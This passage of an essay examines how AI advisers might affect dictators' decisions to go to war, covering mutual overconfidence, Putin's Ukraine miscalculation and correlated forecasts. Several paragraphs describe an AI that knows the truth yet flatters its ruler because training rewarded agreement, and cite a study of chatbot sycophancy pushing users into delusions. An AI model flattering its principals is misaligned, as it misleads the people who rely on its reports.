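The calculations above assume that both sides judge their chances correctly. Suppose instead that the dictator and his rival each believe they have a 70% chance of winning. Each expects 0.6 from a war, and no division of a prize worth 1 can give both 0.6, so they fight. Rendall and colleagues think AI could make this kind of mistake more common. A government can count an enemy's planes and missiles, but it can only guess what the enemy's AI can do, and a hidden cyberattack may already have disabled weapons the government is relying on.

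Dictators are especially likely to misjudge a war. In February 2022 Putin evidently expected Kyiv to fall quickly, but his forces had to withdraw from around the city within six weeks. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine* models how rational rulers come to make such errors. Repression makes a ruler safer for the moment but gives him more to lose if he ever falls. He therefore gives more weight to loyalty over competence in his subordinates, which makes a disastrous decision more likely.

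In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue that AI can seriously undermine autocracies by reinforcing their ideologies and fantasies at the expense of a better understanding of the world (quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*). Some people expect the opposite, that AI will keep a ruler better informed by giving him facts that his subordinates would hide. A democracy's AI also learns from biased data, but people harmed by the bias can complain publicly, whereas in a dictatorship the complaints may never reach the ruler.

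Suppose a ruler thinks he has an even chance of winning a war, and then three AI systems, each right 90% of the time, all predict victory. If their errors are independent, he should now be more than 99% confident. If all three learned from the same army reports and always agree, they count as one prediction, and he should be 90% confident. If the army would have sent favorable reports regardless of the truth, he should still think his chance is 50%. He could not tell from the predictions alone which of these cases he was in.

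A superintelligence could check the army's reports against other records, just as it could check a policeman's. If the army listed 1,000 tanks but had bought tracks for only 300, the system would soon detect the mismatch. So the argument of Farrell and his co-authors applies best to AI that learns mainly from the regime's own records, and less to a system that can check those records independently.

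But a system that knew the truth might still tell the ruler what pleased him, if its training had rewarded that. Flattery by chatbots can already have serious results. CyberPeace describes a 2026 study by Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues of how a chatbot that keeps agreeing with a user's suspicions can make him more and more confident, until he acts on a delusion. According to Arkeus' *Delusional Spiraling*, the researchers' simulations showed this happening more often, even to perfectly rational users, when the chatbot flattered them only 10% of the time. The users were simulated, and a head of state has other sources of information. But he also has more power than most users to punish an adviser who disagrees with him, and he can have an AI adviser retrained.

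A careful ruler could reward his system for accurate forecasts instead of pleasant ones. He could test it on questions that are soon settled, such as the size of the next harvest or the result of a foreign election, and trust it more as its record improved. This would probably make it a better adviser than a frightened general. Wars are a harder test because they are rare and each one is different. Fearon argues that even a superintelligence could not predict a war's outcome with certainty, since too much depends on hidden information and chance. Before the invasion of Ukraine, many Western analysts who had no reason to flatter Putin also expected Kyiv to fall within days, largely because they misjudged how hard the Ukrainians would fight.

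An honest system would therefore often give the ruler a wide range of possible outcomes when he wanted a yes or a no. He could also ignore its answer. In the months before Germany invaded in June 1941, Stalin received dozens of warnings of the attack, some with the right date. He decided that the British were trying to trick him into a war, and kept his army from preparing properly.
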